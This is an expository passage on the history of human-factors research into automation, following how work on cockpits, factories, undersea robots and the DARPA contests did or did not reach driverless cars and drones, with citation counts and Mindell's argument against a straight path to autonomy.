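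Road agencies mostly paid for new experiments on drivers rather than simply assuming that results from pilots would apply. After Congress called for a prototype automated highway in 1991, the Federal Highway Administration hired Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, to work with the University of Iowa on a study of how drivers would enter and leave automated lanes. Honeywell could plausibly have brought cockpit ideas into this work. The government dropped the highway project after a demonstration near San Diego in 1997. NHTSA later paid researchers at Virginia Tech to test how drivers respond when a car asks them to take over, and published the results in 2015.

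### The accident investigators

The NTSB investigates both air and road accidents, and the same board members vote on the findings for both. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the Board when it reported on the Williston, Tempe and Mountain View crashes, had been an airline pilot for more than two decades. Barry Strauch had retired from the Board's staff when his tribute to Bainbridge appeared in 2017.

The 1982 committee had complained that accident records listed human error as a cause without giving the reasons for the error. The Board did try to explain drivers' behaviour in its reports on partly automated cars, and its Tempe report cited laboratory research on monitoring that the Navy and NASA had supported. By this route, though, aviation research reached carmakers only after people had died in cars already on the road. The Board also cannot make manufacturers follow its recommendations.

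### Factories, power plants and the seabed

Some of the most influential ideas began outside aviation. Bainbridge earned her doctorate in 1972 for research on the operators of industrial processes. Strauch thinks the strongest influence on her 1983 paper was probably Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how these operators use skill, rules and knowledge. But the industries could be slow to act on this research. Sheridan recalled that the nuclear power industry suddenly "discovered" human factors after the Three Mile Island accident.

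Factory researchers ran into the same problem as cockpit researchers. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1985 study by Lars Harms-Ringdahl of Swedish accidents involving machines with control systems. A quarter of the accidents happened while a worker was correcting something that had gone wrong, most often by freeing stuck material. In his case studies, workers had to make such corrections quickly to keep production going, sometimes using procedures they had invented. They had little information from the machine about its state.

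The automation had taken over routine work and left people to handle the disturbances, as Bainbridge had described two years earlier. According to a later review of accidents in automatic production, also described by Gawron, automation tends to make accidents less frequent but more severe. Researchers could therefore learn about the ironies of automation without studying aircraft.

Remotely operated machines had another origin. Sheridan wrote that by the mid-1980s engineers had spent three decades developing them for work too dangerous to do in person, in space, on the seabed, and in nuclear plants, construction and mining. Drones have as much in common with these machines as with airliners, because their operators also work through cameras and a delayed communication link.

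### The DARPA driving contests

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held three contests for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a desert course of more than 140. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won. Carnegie Mellon University won the 2007 contest, in which vehicles drove among other traffic on the streets of a disused air base.

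No one could drive or guide a vehicle once it had started, although officials could stop it by radio. Studying how well a person would monitor the vehicle or take over from it therefore didn't help a team in the contest. The teams' published accounts are mainly about sensors, maps, route planning and control.

People still contributed before the race began. DARPA gave teams the route two hours before the start of its 2005 Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, and Carnegie Mellon had staff check and adjust its vehicle's path and speeds. Like the planners who programmed the Global Hawk drone before each flight, the staff had to make their corrections in advance. Stanford's engineers used recordings of a human driver to teach their car how much to slow down on rough ground. The recordings provided useful knowledge about driving, but not about supervision.

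Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, later ran the project and then co-founded Aurora. Dave Ferguson, also from that team, co-founded Nuro. Kyle Vogt of Cruise worked on an entry in the 2004 contest as a student.

The contests shaped driverless cars more directly than cockpit research did, at least by supplying people who built them. The teams' papers lack human factors work because of the contest rules, so they can't show whether the engineers had read Bainbridge or Wiener. But Google still let its own employees supervise cars on the freeway in 2012, and dropped the idea after watching the recordings. It attributed the decision to what the employees had done, not to research on pilots.

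### What citations can show

Strauch's count of about 1,800 works citing Bainbridge, more than three times as many as for Wiener and Curry, came from Google Scholar in early November 2016. A 1990 paper by Don Norman on the design of automation had 488. Bainbridge's paper had gained ten citations in about two weeks. That rate would give roughly 260 a year, compared with an average of about 55 a year since 1983:

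10 / 2 × 52 = 260

1,800 / 33 ≈ 55

Two weeks is a short sample, and researchers now publish far more papers in every field, so this is weak evidence that Bainbridge's influence was accelerating, but better evidence that people were still reading her. The gap between her and the other two also suggests that a general argument from process control spread further than one about cockpits, although her paper was only about three pages long and applied to any automated system. In 2012 Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reviewed three areas of technology in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* to see where her ironies persisted.

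Janssen and colleagues searched 50 years of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* and found that 218 of its 3,249 articles, about 7 per cent, had "automation", "automated" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords.

| Period | Articles on automation | All articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 13 | 334 |
| 1980–1989 | 82 | 696 |
| 1990–1999 | 37 | 764 |
| 2000–2009 | 49 | 728 |
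| 2010–2019 | 37 | 727 |

The peak in the 1980s came from research on subjects other than cockpits. About 25 of the papers from the 1970s and 1980s were about psychological tests run by computer, and the most cited papers of the 1980s proposed ways to transfer experts' knowledge into machines. Work on safety-critical tasks was most common in the 1990s and early 2000s, and it covered factories and power plants as well as flying and driving.

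Janssen and his colleagues warned that their keyword search would catch some irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. Much aviation research also appeared in other journals. To measure how much aviation contributed, someone would have to count how many citations in the papers on drones and cars lead back to aviation. Neither Strauch nor Janssen and his colleagues did this.

### Has everyone forgotten the cockpit research?

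Valerie Gawron of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wrote seven reports on aviation automation research and accidents from 1970 to 2000 because, in her words, "a whole generation of research has been forgotten". She blamed the renaming of human factors as cognitive engineering and of automation as autonomy. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, which introduces the series, adds that a third of US engineers had retired or would retire within ten years.

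Gawron offers no citation counts, and those Strauch collected suggest the opposite of her claim. Published papers would also remain available during a shortage of engineers. Her claim is more convincing if it refers to companies. Williams found that drone makers had not based their displays on established aviation practice, and Casner and Hutchins complained in 2019 that the car industry had paid little attention to aviation's findings. Uber had one person do two people's jobs in its test cars, decades after psychologists had shown how poorly people monitor reliable machines. Its managers may have been unaware of that research rather than forgetting it.

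### Mindell's argument against a straight line

Gawron wanted designers to remember what people had learned about automated aircraft. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, thought designers had also misunderstood where automation was heading. He had joined a deep-sea robotics laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1988 and later worked on automated aircraft. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell (2015) argued against the belief that vehicles progress from human control to remote control and then to full autonomy.

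In a talk at Google that October, Mindell used these cases:

- Engineers on the Apollo programme first imagined a computer with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The finished system gave the astronauts much more control, and Neil Armstrong switched to a less automated mode for the first landing.
- At Woods Hole, Mindell and his colleagues expected robots to replace crewed submarines and then to work alone. Instead, engineers gave the autonomous vehicles sound links to the ship, and built others that could switch between remote and autonomous control. The crewed submarine Alvin received software written for autonomous vehicles.
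- Some airlines moved away from automatic landing towards displays that guide the pilot, who still flies the aircraft onto the runway.

Mindell called his ideal "the perfect five", after the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. A person would stay in control and could turn the automation up or down as the situation required. He predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, and told MIT News that he had "40 years' worth of examples".

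Mindell's historical claim is stronger than his forecast. The undersea and Apollo cases show that engineers often add human control when a machine leaves the laboratory, and Waymo's remote staff fit that pattern. But he also said that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control". If the wrapper includes everyone who programs a vehicle, sends it out or responds to its requests for guidance, no vehicle could be a counterexample.

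His forecast has held so far if it was about numbers on the road, since partly automated cars still vastly outnumber Waymo's. But passengers have been more willing to give up control than he expected. By 2026 Waymo was making about 400,000 paid trips a week with nobody in the driver's seat. Drones have also moved closer to the steady progression toward autonomy that he rejected, from the hand-flown Predator to delivery aircraft that, under the FAA's proposal, nobody could fly by hand.

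The difference may come from the kind of work. James Kinsey, an engineer at Woods Hole, told Mindell that his undersea vehicles needed to understand more context than they could get, because explorers' tasks are poorly defined and the environment keeps changing. A taxi ride has a fixed destination on a mapped road, and the company can learn from millions of similar trips. Where the map is wrong, a driverless taxi has the same problem as Kinsey's vehicles. In 2015 Mindell said he had a lot of trouble imagining someone asleep in a car speeding down the highway. Waymo's passengers could later do this on freeways, until those rides stopped after the company's cars drove into closed construction areas.
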